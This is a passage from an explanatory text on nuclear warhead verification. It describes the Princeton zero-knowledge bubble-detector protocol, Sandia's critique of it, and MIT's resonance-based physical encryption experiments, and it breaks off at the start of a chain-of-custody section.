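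The steps below follow *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013). Some later details come from *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016).

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a deployment site. The parties seal it and the warheads due for testing in containers, and guard them on the way to the dismantlement plant.
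2. The two sides agree on a number, $N_{\max}$, which is the bubble count a detector would reach with nothing in front of the beam.
3. The inspector announces which orientations of the container and which detector positions to use.
4. With the inspector out of the room, the host works out the count $f$ that a genuine warhead will add at each position, from its own earlier measurements or from simulations. It preloads each detector with about $N_{\max} - f$ bubbles and wraps it in opaque material. The preloads together form a kind of photographic negative of the warhead.
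5. The host presents two sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
6. A generator sends neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) through each item. Both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments.
7. The parties unwrap the detectors and count the bubbles. Every detector should show $N_{\max}$, apart from random variation.
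8. The inspector selects some of the detectors for a check. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and the parties expose them again to confirm that they work.

Unlike with an information barrier, the inspector can examine the detectors afterwards, because a successful test leaves nothing secret in them. The neutron generator and the bubble-counting equipment still contain electronics, but they hold no secret data when the test succeeds, so the host has less reason to keep inspectors away from them.

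### Why a match reveals nothing

Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that records 2,000 on average will sometimes record 1,960 or 2,050. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose typical variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the average. If this variation depended on $f$, the inspector could learn the secret from it.

It doesn't, provided that the preload is random in the same way. The preload has a mean of $N_{\max} - f$ and the measurement a mean of $f$. The probability that they add up to $n$ bubbles is

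$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{e^{-(N_{\max}-f)}(N_{\max}-f)^{n-k}}{(n-k)!}\cdot\frac{e^{-f}f^{k}}{k!} = \frac{e^{-N_{\max}}\,N_{\max}^{\,n}}{n!}$$

Applying the binomial theorem to the sum eliminates $f$, leaving a Poisson distribution with mean $N_{\max}$ for every possible warhead. An inspector who knew $N_{\max}$ could have drawn readings from the same distribution with a random number generator, without measuring the warhead, so the protocol meets the condition that Goldwasser and colleagues set for digital proofs.

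The number of preloaded bubbles must vary randomly. If the host preloaded exactly $N_{\max} - f$ bubbles, all the variation in the final total would come from the warhead measurement, and an inspector who saw enough totals could calculate $f$ from their spread. Exposing the detector to a neutron source for a shorter time gives the preload the right amount of randomness.

If one detector, or pixel, has $N_{\max} = 5{,}000$ and a genuine warhead lets 2,000 counts through, the preload is about 3,000 ± 55 counts and the measurement adds 2,000 ± 45. The total is 5,000 ± 71, so readings of 4,950 or 5,060 are unremarkable. A genuine warhead that let 3,500 counts through would be matched with a preload of about 1,500 and would produce the same total and spread.

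Now suppose the host has removed some metal, so that 2,300 counts get through and the total averages 5,300. This exceeds the agreed number by 4.2 times the normal variation, and a genuine warhead would be this far off in a given pixel only about once in 45,000 measurements. With $N_{\max} = 1{,}000$, the same 6 percent difference would be 60 bubbles against a normal variation of 32, which is easy to miss. A higher $N_{\max}$ makes the test more sensitive, but it takes longer to reach, and a single tube can hold only a limited number of bubbles.

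### Why the inspector chooses last

A host with one fake has to decide how to preload two sets of detectors. If both suit the genuine warhead, the fake fails. If one suits the fake, the host escapes only when the inspector happens to put that set behind the fake, which has a probability of one half. Over $k$ rounds with fresh preloads, the chance of lucky pairings every time is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

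or about 3 percent after five rounds and 0.1 percent after ten. Preloading both sets halfway between the two objects doesn't rescue the host. In the example above, both items would then be off by 150 bubbles in that pixel in every round, and repeated tests would reveal it.

Testing more items together makes each round more effective. Philippe and colleagues considered $n$ items, including the reference, with one set of detectors for each. The host's best plan is either to present a single fake or to make every item except the reference a fake, and in both cases the chance of a lucky assignment is $1/n$. With five fakes among ten items, the chance is only 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to place the five matching sets. If the test also misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, a host who follows the best plan with ten items escapes detection with probability $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.19$.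 Three independent repetitions reduce that to less than 1 percent.

As with any template, all of this shows only that the items match one another.

### What the simulations could detect

The 2012 proposal relied on hypothetical detectors that would keep only part of each count, because they would return to 0 after reaching 7. Glaser and colleagues simulated a simplified plutonium pit and found that the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead or of plutonium oxide containing the same mass of plutonium.

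In 2013 they replaced the imaginary detectors with 367 bubble detectors and the pit with the British Test Object, a set of nested rings that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. The object contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. In the simulation, the host cheated by swapping the tungsten for lead. With $N_{\max}$ at 1,000 and a limit strict enough to reject 5 percent of genuine items, the best statistical test missed fewer than 1 percent of the fakes with readings from only 60 to 65 detectors. Genuine items that failed would be tested again.

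This fake was easy to catch because the host had replaced all the tungsten. The three researchers then published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) in *Nature*, with simulations that raised $N_{\max}$ to 5,000. Glaser and Goldston's 2015 presentation at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, shows a harder case from that work, in which the host removes 543 grams, or 7 percent of the tungsten, from one segment of the outer ring. The *Nature* paper reports "a high degree of discrimination" in its diversion scenarios.

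A 14 MeV beam is good at showing where dense material is, but less good at showing which isotope it is. At this energy uranium-235 and uranium-238 split almost equally readily, so a host might try to replace one with the other. Detectors to the side of the beam help, because they pick up neutrons from fission chain reactions inside the object, which do differ between the two. Glaser and Goldston also simulated a second beam at about 300,000 electronvolts, together with detectors that respond only above 500,000. The beam itself leaves no bubbles in such detectors, but the faster neutrons from fission do. In the simulation this distinguished an 8-centimetre ball of weapons-grade plutonium, 93.7 percent plutonium-239, from an identical ball with only 81.2 percent. (The resonance methods in the next section identify isotopes more directly.)

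In a simulation, the detectors are identical and the objects are positioned exactly. The 2013 calculation also left out neutrons that bounce back from the walls of the room. Glaser and colleagues expected to be able to control such effects, but still had to demonstrate this with real equipment.

### The experiment at Princeton

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the cubes, about 110 centimetres from a 14 MeV neutron generator.

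Each exposure lasted about four minutes and would have left about 120 bubbles in a detector with nothing in front of it. The team kept the number low because bubbles hide one another in the photographs used for counting, and it still had to correct for the overlap. It repeated each test ten times and added up the results, which gave an effective $N_{\max}$ of 1,191. The score in the table measures how far the seven totals differed from that number, and it should average 7 for a genuine item.

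| Cubes under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Below 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Below 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The equipment easily detected three of the four fakes, but the fourth was borderline. It would fail under a rule that rejects 5 percent of genuine items, but would easily pass at the one-in-a-million false-alarm rate that Fetter and Cochran wanted for gamma-ray templates. Philippe and colleagues recommended a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such results. If the swap's effect is about as large as this one score suggests, collecting four times as many bubbles throughout would raise the score to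 about 50, enough for the fake to fail even at the one-in-a-million rate.

The team also tested whether a match leaked information. With the genuine pattern, the seven totals scattered around $N_{\max}$ with no sign of the cubes. The average squared deviation was 2,646, close to the predicted 2,964. The team then resampled its data 1,000 times and found that the variation grew with the bubble count as expected from Poisson statistics, so the detectors added no pattern of their own.

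But an ideal test would have had an average squared deviation of only 1,191. Some of the extra variation came from calibrating the detectors, and some came from the host's limited measurements of the reference. The variation from the host's measurements depends on the secret image. Seven readings are far too few to reveal anything about the image, but many inspections together could. Philippe and colleagues concluded that the host would have to measure its warheads for longer beforehand to prevent this.

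The experiment showed that preloading works and that one row of simple detectors can catch the removal of a single steel cube. It tested only one orientation and one beam energy, and used no nuclear material. The fakes were straightforward, whereas a state would design its fake to let neutrons through in nearly the same pattern as the warhead.

### What an inspector must not be able to measure

This protocol protects the prover less than a digital zero-knowledge proof, which works even if the verifier cheats. Philippe and colleagues assumed that the inspector follows the protocol and has access only to the bubble count. An inspector who could also measure the slight radioactivity that neutrons cause in the detectors, for example, might learn something they couldn't learn from the count.

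Fresh bubbles must also look exactly like preloaded ones. If bubbles change visibly with age, an inspector could count the old ones separately and work out the preload, which would reveal the warhead's shape. "Can we distinguish a fresh bubble from a pre-loaded bubble?" Glaser asked in a 2014 interview with Physics World, when he was preparing to test the equipment.

Fisch and colleagues developed a formal way to deal with such assumptions. They split a protocol into a logical layer, such as the rules for the marbles, and a physical layer, such as pouring the marbles into a bucket and sealing it. They can then prove mathematically that the logical layer is secure if every physical operation works as described, though only engineers can establish that the operations work. The model also assumes that people avoid cheating when others would catch them, because a proof can't stop an inspector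 from tearing the wrapping off a detector.

The framework did not show how to prove every physical property in this way. *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, by the same researchers, Fisch, Freund and Naor, took up the general problem with circuits whose digital contents the parties can destroy after use. That would bring back the electronics that the bubble detectors were meant to avoid.

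### The objections from Sandia

On 3 September 2014, Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the *Nature* paper. The panel included specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control, and one member had taken part in the Princeton group's exercise to find weaknesses. Marleau and colleagues concluded in their 2015 report that zero-knowledge proofs were a useful model for warhead inspection but that the analogy "breaks down quickly".

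A computer can run another round of a digital proof in moments, but a neutron measurement might take anywhere from tens of minutes to hours. A single wrong answer in a digital proof also shows that the prover is cheating, whereas a genuine warhead can fail a measurement by chance. The panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements on each object.

The parties' motives are also more complicated than in cryptography, where the prover always wants to pass. A state might fail a test on purpose to keep its rivals guessing, and the panel recalled that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iraq's neighbours to believe it had nuclear weapons. In addition, a record of a digital zero-knowledge proof convinces nobody except the original verifier, who could have fabricated it. Cryptographers regard that as an advantage, but it would be a drawback for two governments that want to convince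 the rest of the world that they are disarming. A list of detectors that all read about 5,000 would be poor evidence for anyone who was not in the room.

The panel also pointed out that the protocol assumes a genuine reference warhead, and saw no way to avoid this. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a conference paper on the same review, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues stress that this warhead must be available at every inspection, whereas a stored gamma-ray template needs it only once. Glaser and colleagues had suggested that the inspector could measure the reference only occasionally, since the possibility of a measurement would deter the host from cheating. This would save time, but the warhead would still have to be present at each inspection.

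The most serious objection was that even an honest host could leak information about the warhead. If the warhead is slightly to one side of where the host expected, the edges of its components show up as a line of high counts beside a line of low ones. The counts also reveal part of the preload if the beam is too weak, and all of it if the beam never comes on.

Small errors can also add up over many inspections without causing a single failure. Suppose the same misalignment adds an average of 10 bubbles to one pixel with $N_{\max} = 5{,}000$. Nobody could notice this in one inspection, where the count has a standard deviation of about 71. But the average over 1,000 inspections has a standard deviation of only about 2.2, so anyone who has kept the results can easily see the extra 10 bubbles.

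The panel was much more enthusiastic about the inspector's delayed choice, its name for letting the inspector match detectors with objects after the host has prepared them. It considered this one of the most important parts of the proposal, although the *Nature* paper had not emphasised it. The host can keep control of the detectors, the measurement and the data, and the inspector still gains confidence that the objects match. The method does not depend on neutrons or bubbles, so it could also reduce the need to authenticate equipment in other kinds of inspection. It resembles choosing information barriers at random from a batch, but here the random choice tests the warheads as well as the equipment.

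### Protecting a host that makes a mistake

The Princeton group had presented the leak from a failed test partly as an advantage, because a host that cheats risks exposing its own design. But an honest host that puts a detector in the wrong place runs the same risk. The group acknowledged this in the INMM volume, a few months before the Sandia exercise, and thought the system might need a fail-safe.

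One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. Glaser and colleagues had already suggested this in a note to their 2013 paper, and the Sandia panel proposed it too. The statistical tests need only the totals, not their positions, so a fake warhead still fails them. The inspector can see that some totals are wrong but can't turn them into a picture. The panel was not sure this would be enough, because the spread of the totals might still reveal something.

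At Los Alamos in March 2015, Glaser and Goldston offered two ways for the host to check the results before the inspector sees them. In the first, the parties photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped, so the result is on record. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if they show only $N_{\max}$ and random noise. The inspector counts the bubbles and compares them with the developed photographs to confirm that the host has changed nothing. In the second, the host removes some of the detectors to check, and the inspector reads the rest. This works only if the host cannot remove exactly the detectors that would reveal a fake.

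Both methods give the host a chance to withhold bad results, and the panel warned that this would weaken the inspector's delayed choice. The parties can limit the damage by restricting the number of refusals. A host with one fake would have to refuse about half the time, while an honest host would refuse only after a mistake. Over ten rounds with no refusals allowed, the cheating host's chance of avoiding detection is 1 in 1,024. Allowing one refusal raises it to 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent.

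The panel raised another problem that these methods do not solve. Inspectors usually want to see equipment reject a false object before they trust it, but when the preload is secret, a rejection leaks information. The panel suggested letting inspectors bring their own false object, but did not settle how to share the result safely. The check in step 8 partly addresses the problem, because it shows that the detectors respond to neutrons, and it does so after the parties have erased the secret. The parties could also preload the same detectors for a set of ordinary metal cubes, then move one cube and let the inspector watch the test fail.

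## Physical encryption with nuclear resonances

The preloaded detectors conceal a warhead's shape well, but uranium-235 and uranium-238 are hard to distinguish with their 14 MeV beam. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a method to distinguish isotopes, using radiation that each isotope absorbs at its own set of energies. They hide the result by putting an extra object of secret composition in the beam, a technique called physical encryption.

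### Why each isotope has its own energies

A nucleus can have only certain levels of energy. It readily absorbs a photon (a particle of light, here a gamma ray) only if the photon carries exactly enough energy to raise it to a higher level. It then drops back and usually emits a photon of the same or slightly lower energy in a new direction. Physicists call this nuclear resonance fluorescence. The levels depend on the number of neutrons as well as protons, so two isotopes of the same element absorb at different energies. Uranium-238 has strong resonances at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV.

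These resonances are only about one electronvolt wide, while even a good germanium detector blurs energies by about a thousand electronvolts, so a detector facing the beam would hardly register the loss of the few photons that a warhead had removed. But a foil of the same isotope behind the warhead re-emits only photons at the resonance, so a detector aimed at the foil from the side can measure how many got through.

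Slow neutrons have resonances too. Uranium-235 absorbs them strongly at 8.8 electronvolts, uranium-238 at 6.7 and plutonium-239 at 7.8.

### How a secret foil hides the reading

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, proposed using the foil to hide the measurement as well. The host makes the foil from the isotopes in the warhead and keeps the amounts secret. A beam of photons passes through the warhead and hits the foil, and lead shielding stops the detectors from seeing the warhead directly. In simplified form, the count at one resonance is

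$$R = F(X)\,e^{-\mu D}$$

where $D$ is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, $\mu$ is how strongly it absorbs at that energy, and $F(X)$ is the count that a foil of thickness $X$ would give with no warhead in the beam.

Suppose the inspector records 1,000 counts. The inspector can't tell whether the warhead let through 20 percent of the resonant photons to a foil that would give 5,000 counts with nothing in the way, or 50 percent to a foil that would give 2,000. But if the next object also gives 1,000 counts with the same foil, it must absorb as much as the first one did. With the 5,000-count foil, a fake that let through 60 percent of the photons instead of 20 would give 3,000 counts.

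This works only if nobody changes the foil between the two measurements. A host with a fake that absorbed too little could swap in a thinner foil and bring the count back down to 1,000, so both sides have to guard the foil. Inspectors can at least check that it contains the right isotopes, because their lines appear in the spectrum.

The detector records only one count for each resonance, not an image, but that count still depends partly on the object's shape. For example, suppose a plate covers the whole beam and lets half the photons through. If the host cuts it in two and stacks the pieces over half the beam, a quarter of the photons get through on that side and all of them on the other, so the same amount of metal now lets through an average of 62.5 percent. A host could still design a fake to match from one direction, so inspectors compare the two objects in several randomly chosen orientations.

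Kemp and colleagues wrote that their system could check an object's structure and composition "to arbitrary precision" without revealing either. On Twitter, Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. The same group has been more cautious in later work, especially about secrecy.

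One reason for caution is that many readings combined can reveal an object's structure. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated balls with one, two and three layers, took 1,030 readings of each with 1 percent noise, and roughly reconstructed the layers from those readings alone. The simulation assumed perfectly round objects with a known centre and left out the foil, so the result doesn't break the MIT scheme, but it gives the host good reason to limit the number of readings and to change the foil for each orientation.

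### The first experiment

*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) tested the idea on stand-ins for warheads. The "genuine" object was about 3 millimetres of depleted uranium between two layers of plastic, which represented the explosive. The hoax had lead in place of the uranium, with the same mass per unit area to within 1 percent. A second pair had twice as much metal, and a partial hoax had lead in place of half the uranium.

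An electron beam striking a gold and copper target produced photons with energies up to 2.52 MeV. These passed through the object to a foil of depleted uranium and aluminium. Three germanium detectors behind lead measured the photons coming from the foil. Measuring each object took about an hour. The team added up the signal from six uranium lines and divided the difference between the two objects' totals by its statistical uncertainty.

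| Object tested | Difference from the genuine object, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same uranium object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All lead, single thickness (two measurements) | 7.9 and 9.8 |
| All lead, double thickness | 10.7 |
| Half lead, double thickness | 4.6 |

With the alarm threshold set at 3 standard deviations, the test caught every hoax and passed the genuine object, but it would also reject about one genuine warhead in 370 by chance. Fetter and Cochran wanted a false-alarm rate of one in a million for gamma-ray templates. Meeting that rate here would require a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations, and the half-lead hoax would then pass.

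Counting for longer would make the hoax stand out more, but it could also cause a false alarm on the genuine object. Vavrek and colleagues attribute most of the genuine object's score of 1.7 to changes in the beam from one day to the next. If they are right, quadrupling the counting time would roughly double the score to 3.4, above the alarm threshold of 3, so the beam would have to be steadier as well as stronger.

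Away from uranium's resonance lines, the spectra of the lead and uranium objects differed by only a few percent when the team measured both on the same day, so an ordinary X-ray would probably have missed the substitution.

Real warheads are much thicker, and the useful lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those in the experiment. With the laboratory's beam and three detectors, measuring the worst case that Vavrek and colleagues considered, plutonium inside a thick uranium shell, would take more than a year. They estimated that a purpose-built facility with a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors would need about five hours for each orientation of each object. A warhead with a uranium core would take 15 to 20 minutes. They put the cost at about $5 million, which is modest for a dismantlement plant.

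### What several lines give away

Having more than one line in the spectrum weakens the encryption. Each line gives the inspector another equation with the same two unknowns, the thickness of the isotope in the warhead and in the foil. With enough lines and a few approximations, the inspector might be able to solve for both.

To address this, Vavrek and colleagues propose also putting plates of warhead material, again in secret amounts, in front of the warhead. An inspector who solves the equations then learns only the combined thickness of the warhead and plates, which is an upper limit for the warhead. With the plates in place, the foil no longer has to be secret. The team left the plates out of the experiment because they would have absorbed part of the beam, so the experiment tested the method's ability to catch hoaxes much more thoroughly than its secrecy. They also wanted a full study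 of whether the smooth background between the lines leaks information, and they say the method is not zero-knowledge.

### The same idea with slow neutrons

Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, applied the idea to neutron resonances. Their design imaged the object through a specially shaped mask, and they judged from simulations that it was a physical zero-knowledge proof. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, built a simpler version with a flat filter and a single detector that forms no image.

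Neutrons at these energies are slow enough to time. Over the 15 metres between source and detector, a neutron of 50 electronvolts takes about 150 microseconds and one of 1 electronvolt takes about 1,060. The detector can therefore work out each neutron's energy from its arrival time, and a dip in the spectrum shows which isotope has absorbed neutrons. The inspection has four steps:

1. The parties measure the reference item together with a filter whose composition only the host knows.
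2. They leave the filter in place, swap the reference for the test item and measure again.
3. They compare the two spectra and reject the item if these differ by more than chance allows.
4. They turn both items to a randomly chosen angle, the host supplies a new filter, and they repeat the comparison.

The host changes the filter with the angle so that the inspector always has more unknowns than measurements.

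The university had no plutonium, so Engel and Danagoulian used a cylinder that was nine-tenths molybdenum and one-tenth tungsten by length, to stand in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Each measurement took about five minutes at a large accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Each percentage in the table is the chance that measurements of two identical objects would differ by at least as much as these did.

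| Test object | Facing the beam | Turned 45° | Turned 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cylinder | Pass (94%) | Pass (98%) | Pass (58%) |
| Box with the same two layers | Pass (42%) | Reject | Reject |
| Cylinder, half tungsten | Reject | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cylinder, nine-tenths tungsten | Reject | Not needed | Not needed |

From the front, the box put the same thickness of metal in the beam as the cylinder, so without rotating the objects, inspectors could not have detected the difference however long they counted. Rotation alone would not distinguish two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii, because they look the same from every angle if the beam goes through the centre. Inspectors would also have to shift the objects sideways.

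A more serious practical limit is that a warhead's explosive blocks slow neutrons. In one published estimate of a Soviet design, the explosive would let through only about one neutron in a thousand. Engel and Danagoulian therefore assume that the host has already taken the warhead apart and presents only the plutonium pit. The inspector then needs separate evidence that the pit came out of the warhead.

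In simulations with plutonium, five minutes was enough to detect reactor-grade material or a change of about 2 millimetres in size. If that means 2 millimetres along the beam, or 1 millimetre from each wall, the change amounts to more than a fifth of the plutonium in the 3.4-kilogram example. Detecting a change of 0.1 millimetres would take 400 times as many neutrons, or about 33 hours at the same facility.

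### Why this is not zero-knowledge

Engel and Danagoulian write that they "make no claims" that their method is a zero-knowledge proof. They aim to protect most of the useful information, but not necessarily all of it. With the preloaded detectors, an inspector who sees a match learns nothing, because the expected reading was public beforehand. With their method, the inspector sees a spectrum that nobody could have predicted without knowing the pit and the filter, and can work out the total amount of plutonium in the two together.

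How much this reveals depends on the filter. In their example, the pit is a hollow sphere with walls 4.3 millimetres thick, so the beam crosses 0.86 centimetres of plutonium, and the host adds a 6-centimetre filter. The inspector correctly finds a total of 6.86 centimetres. The pit's mass could then be anywhere from 0, if the filter accounts for all of that thickness, to 45 kilograms, if the pit accounts for all of it and fills its 20-centimetre box. This range is too wide to be useful to the inspector, since about 10 kilograms of bare plutonium is already enough for a chain reaction. The pit's isotopic make-up is almost as uncertain, with the share of plutonium-239 anywhere from 75 to 98 percent.

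In this example the inspector can still conclude that the pit is hollow, because a solid ball of 3.4 kilograms would be 7.6 centimetres across, more than the measured total. Engel and Danagoulian noticed this and suggested a thicker filter.

Repeated inspections could leak much more. The proposed filters are built from thin discs so that the host can choose any thickness from 0 to 6 centimetres. If the host picks at random from that range for 100 measurements of the same type of pit, the chance that at least one filter is thinner than a millimetre is about 81 percent. In that case, the smallest combined thickness the inspector measures would be within a millimetre of the pit's own thickness, apart from measurement error. The host can prevent this by never using a filter thinner than some secret minimum, but it has to decide on this before the measurements begin.

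The spectrum also shows which elements are in the beam, and the presence of some might be secret. The host could add every element with a resonance in the agreed range to its filter, so that detecting an element's lines would not show that the pit contains it. Alternatively, a rotating shutter could let through only neutrons of agreed energies.

### A portable source

The accelerator at Rensselaer is far too big to take to an inspection. Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*, shortened the flight path to 2 metres and used a commercial neutron generator. Small timing errors matter over that distance, so they had to adjust the generator until its pulses were only about a microsecond long.

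Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, measured real nuclear materials for an hour with the sample in place and an hour without it. They estimated that a sample of highly enriched uranium was 94.6 percent uranium-235, give or take 4.8, when the true figure was 93.2. For reactor-grade plutonium, they estimated 77 percent plutonium-239, when the true figure was 80.7. Their plutonium-240 estimate was worse, at 23 percent against a true 18.5, a difference of three times the stated error. They also underestimated the uranium's mass by about a quarter.

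These errors would matter less in a comparison, where the same bias affects both objects. Zalavadia and colleagues recorded the whole spectrum without a secret filter, so they did not test how well a design could be protected. Their results show how much an inspector could learn from an unprotected spectrum after two hours.

### The analog information barrier

Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and Pacific Northwest then used a similar portable set-up, but with a circuit that counts neutrons only in agreed windows of time and never records a spectrum. Each of the circuit's roughly 500 analog components, such as resistors and transistors, is large enough to X-ray or test individually.

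At the end of each neutron pulse, a capacitor starts charging at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the time since the pulse. Two comparators, which switch when the voltage passes a set level, mark the start and end of the window. A transistor short-circuits the detector's signal to ground except during the window, when the signal passes to a stage that selects pulses of the right size for neutrons. A row of lights shows the total in binary. The operator times the run with a stopwatch.

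Only the 15 components of the amplifier that opens and closes the gate carry the raw signal from the detector, so the host has to examine these most carefully for leaks. The inspector still has to check the rest, because a fault in the clock or counter could produce a false match.

The circuit limits what the inspector can see to two counts, and the foil stops the inspector from working backwards from those counts to the warhead.

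In the main test, the first window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds, around the 8.8-electronvolt resonance of uranium-235. The second ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope has a resonance. A lower ratio of the first count rate to the second means more uranium-235 in the beam. Using this ratio corrects for changes in the source between runs only if the source's output stays steady, but it stops a host from imitating uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

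The reference was a foil of highly enriched uranium 0.7 millimetres thick. The hoax was 2 millimetres of depleted uranium, with plastic added to match the reference's plastic case. The table shows the longest run with each. In an inspection, the inspector would see only these figures.

| Object | Count and time at the resonance | Count and time away from it | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 2,321 in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 |
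| Depleted uranium | 1,383 in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 |

Three runs with the enriched uranium over two days gave a combined ratio of 0.372. The difference from 0.482 is about six times its uncertainty. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in a billion tests. The enriched uranium also gave consistent ratios on both days.

The result leaves out a day in between, when the generator became unstable and count rates for the same set-up varied by more than 15 percent. The team corrected that day's data with a digital instrument and got 0.382 and 0.465. These values still differ clearly, but by only about 3.6 times the uncertainty, and the correction relied on the kind of equipment the circuit is meant to replace. Kowitt and colleagues expect that counting in both windows at once would solve the problem, since any drift would affect both counts equally.

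Kowitt and colleagues tested the secret foil much less rigorously than the circuit. They placed half a millimetre of uranium, enriched to 19.8 percent, in front of both objects. This foil contained only about 15 percent as much uranium-235 as the reference, so an inspector who ignored it would not have been far wrong about the reference. In Engel and Danagoulian's plutonium example, the filter was seven times as thick as the metal it hid.

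Other limits are just as important for an actual inspection. The team tested only simple plates and had no plutonium available. It didn't rotate the plates, so it has not shown that two counts can expose a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong shape. It also didn't work out a procedure for certifying the circuit, though it suggests choosing one at random from several copies. Operators set the windows with a digital oscilloscope before disconnecting it. If the first window were set away from the resonance, enriched and depleted uranium could give nearly the same ratio, so the inspector would have to be able to trust the oscilloscope too.

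Using more windows would make the test harder to cheat. In a separate trial with a tungsten plate, the team moved a narrow window step by step across a resonance and reproduced its shape. A resonance widens as the metal gets thicker, which makes its shape difficult to imitate. But each added window lengthens the measurement and gives the inspector another number that could help reveal the warhead's design.

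### A Chinese scheme without a reference warhead

All of these methods need a genuine reference item. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy tried to do without one in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, but their scheme exists only in simulation. It uses no resonances and is closer to the Princeton protocol, although Kowitt and colleagues describe it as building on the MIT work.

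A weak neutron source triggers fission in the warhead's uranium-235 but very little in its uranium-238. The resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall and reach an array of bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the host has filled 60 percent of them with plastic rods in a secret pattern. The wall hides the round shape that the array would otherwise show. A neural network trained on simulated readings from real and fake warheads classifies the object as genuine or fake. One of the fakes had uranium enriched to only 49 percent, and another was missing 4 of the 12 kilograms of uranium in its core.

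Lyu and colleagues also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core, and the network classified them as a genuine warhead. They present this as evidence that the system's output doesn't depend on the design and so cannot reveal it. But it also means that the system, like the attribute tests of the Trilateral Initiative, checks for a property of the material, in this case enough highly enriched uranium, and can't confirm that an item is a warhead. A host could pass by handing over spare material.

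The claim of zero knowledge is doubtful as well. Fakes with less uranium-235 produce noticeably fewer neutrons, which is how the network recognises them. The inspector enters the detector readings into the program, and could probably add them up to estimate how much uranium-235 the warhead contains. The network is also software that both sides would have to trust, and Lyu and colleagues give no error rates for it.

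### Resonances compared with preloaded detectors

The table compares the Princeton experiment with the three MIT ones. The times are for laboratory objects unless it says otherwise.

| | Preloaded detectors | Photon resonances with foil | Neutron resonances with filter | Neutron resonances with analog circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a match shows the inspector | An agreed number plus random noise | A spectrum from the foil | A spectrum of object and filter together | Two counts |
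| Telling isotopes apart | Weak with a 14 MeV beam | Strong | Strong | Strong for the chosen resonance |
| Time | About 40 minutes in ten exposures | About an hour; 15 minutes to 5 hours per orientation estimated for warheads | 5 minutes per orientation | 1 to 2 hours |
| Equipment | Neutron generator and gel tubes | Electron accelerator and germanium detectors | Large accelerator and 15-metre flight path | Portable generator and 2-metre flight path |
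| Suitable object | Closed container | Complete warhead | Bare pit | Bare pit |

When the warhead is genuine and the host is careful, the preloaded detectors protect the design better. Vavrek and colleagues themselves call the Princeton protocol "essentially zero-knowledge". The comparison is less clear when something goes wrong. A misplaced warhead can leave an outline of its edges in an array of preloaded detectors, whereas a single detector records no image. In the simplified foil equation, a failed test reveals the difference in absorption between the two objects, but the foil still hides how much either one absorbs. The MIT methods also don't require the host to predict the reading.

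The resonance methods are better than the Princeton group's method at catching a host that swaps one isotope for another, as a state might do to keep its weapons-grade plutonium and give up reactor-grade plutonium instead. The Princeton group has proposed adding a second, lower-energy beam to catch such swaps, but has only tested this in simulation.

Engel and Danagoulian suggested combining the two approaches by using preloaded, non-electronic detectors with a compact source of slow neutrons. In principle, this would give both isotope sensitivity and a zero-knowledge result. A preloaded detector records only a total count and can't sort neutrons by arrival time, so the beam would have to contain only the chosen energies. The rotating shutter they proposed for protecting secrets might select those energies, but they did not test the combination.

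## Chain of custody, tags and seals

A measurement applies only to the object in front of the detector at that moment. Inspectors who test a bare plutonium pit therefore need separate evidence that it came out of a warhead. Template matching requires similar evidence that the reference warhead came from a missile, because somebody has to move it from there to the detector. Without such evidence, a host could present one genuine warhead ten times under ten serial numbers, or let inspectors measure a genuine warhead and then send a fake to be dismantled.

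To prevent this, inspectors need a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken record and physical protection that show nobody has swapped or altered an item.

### One warhead from missile to disposal

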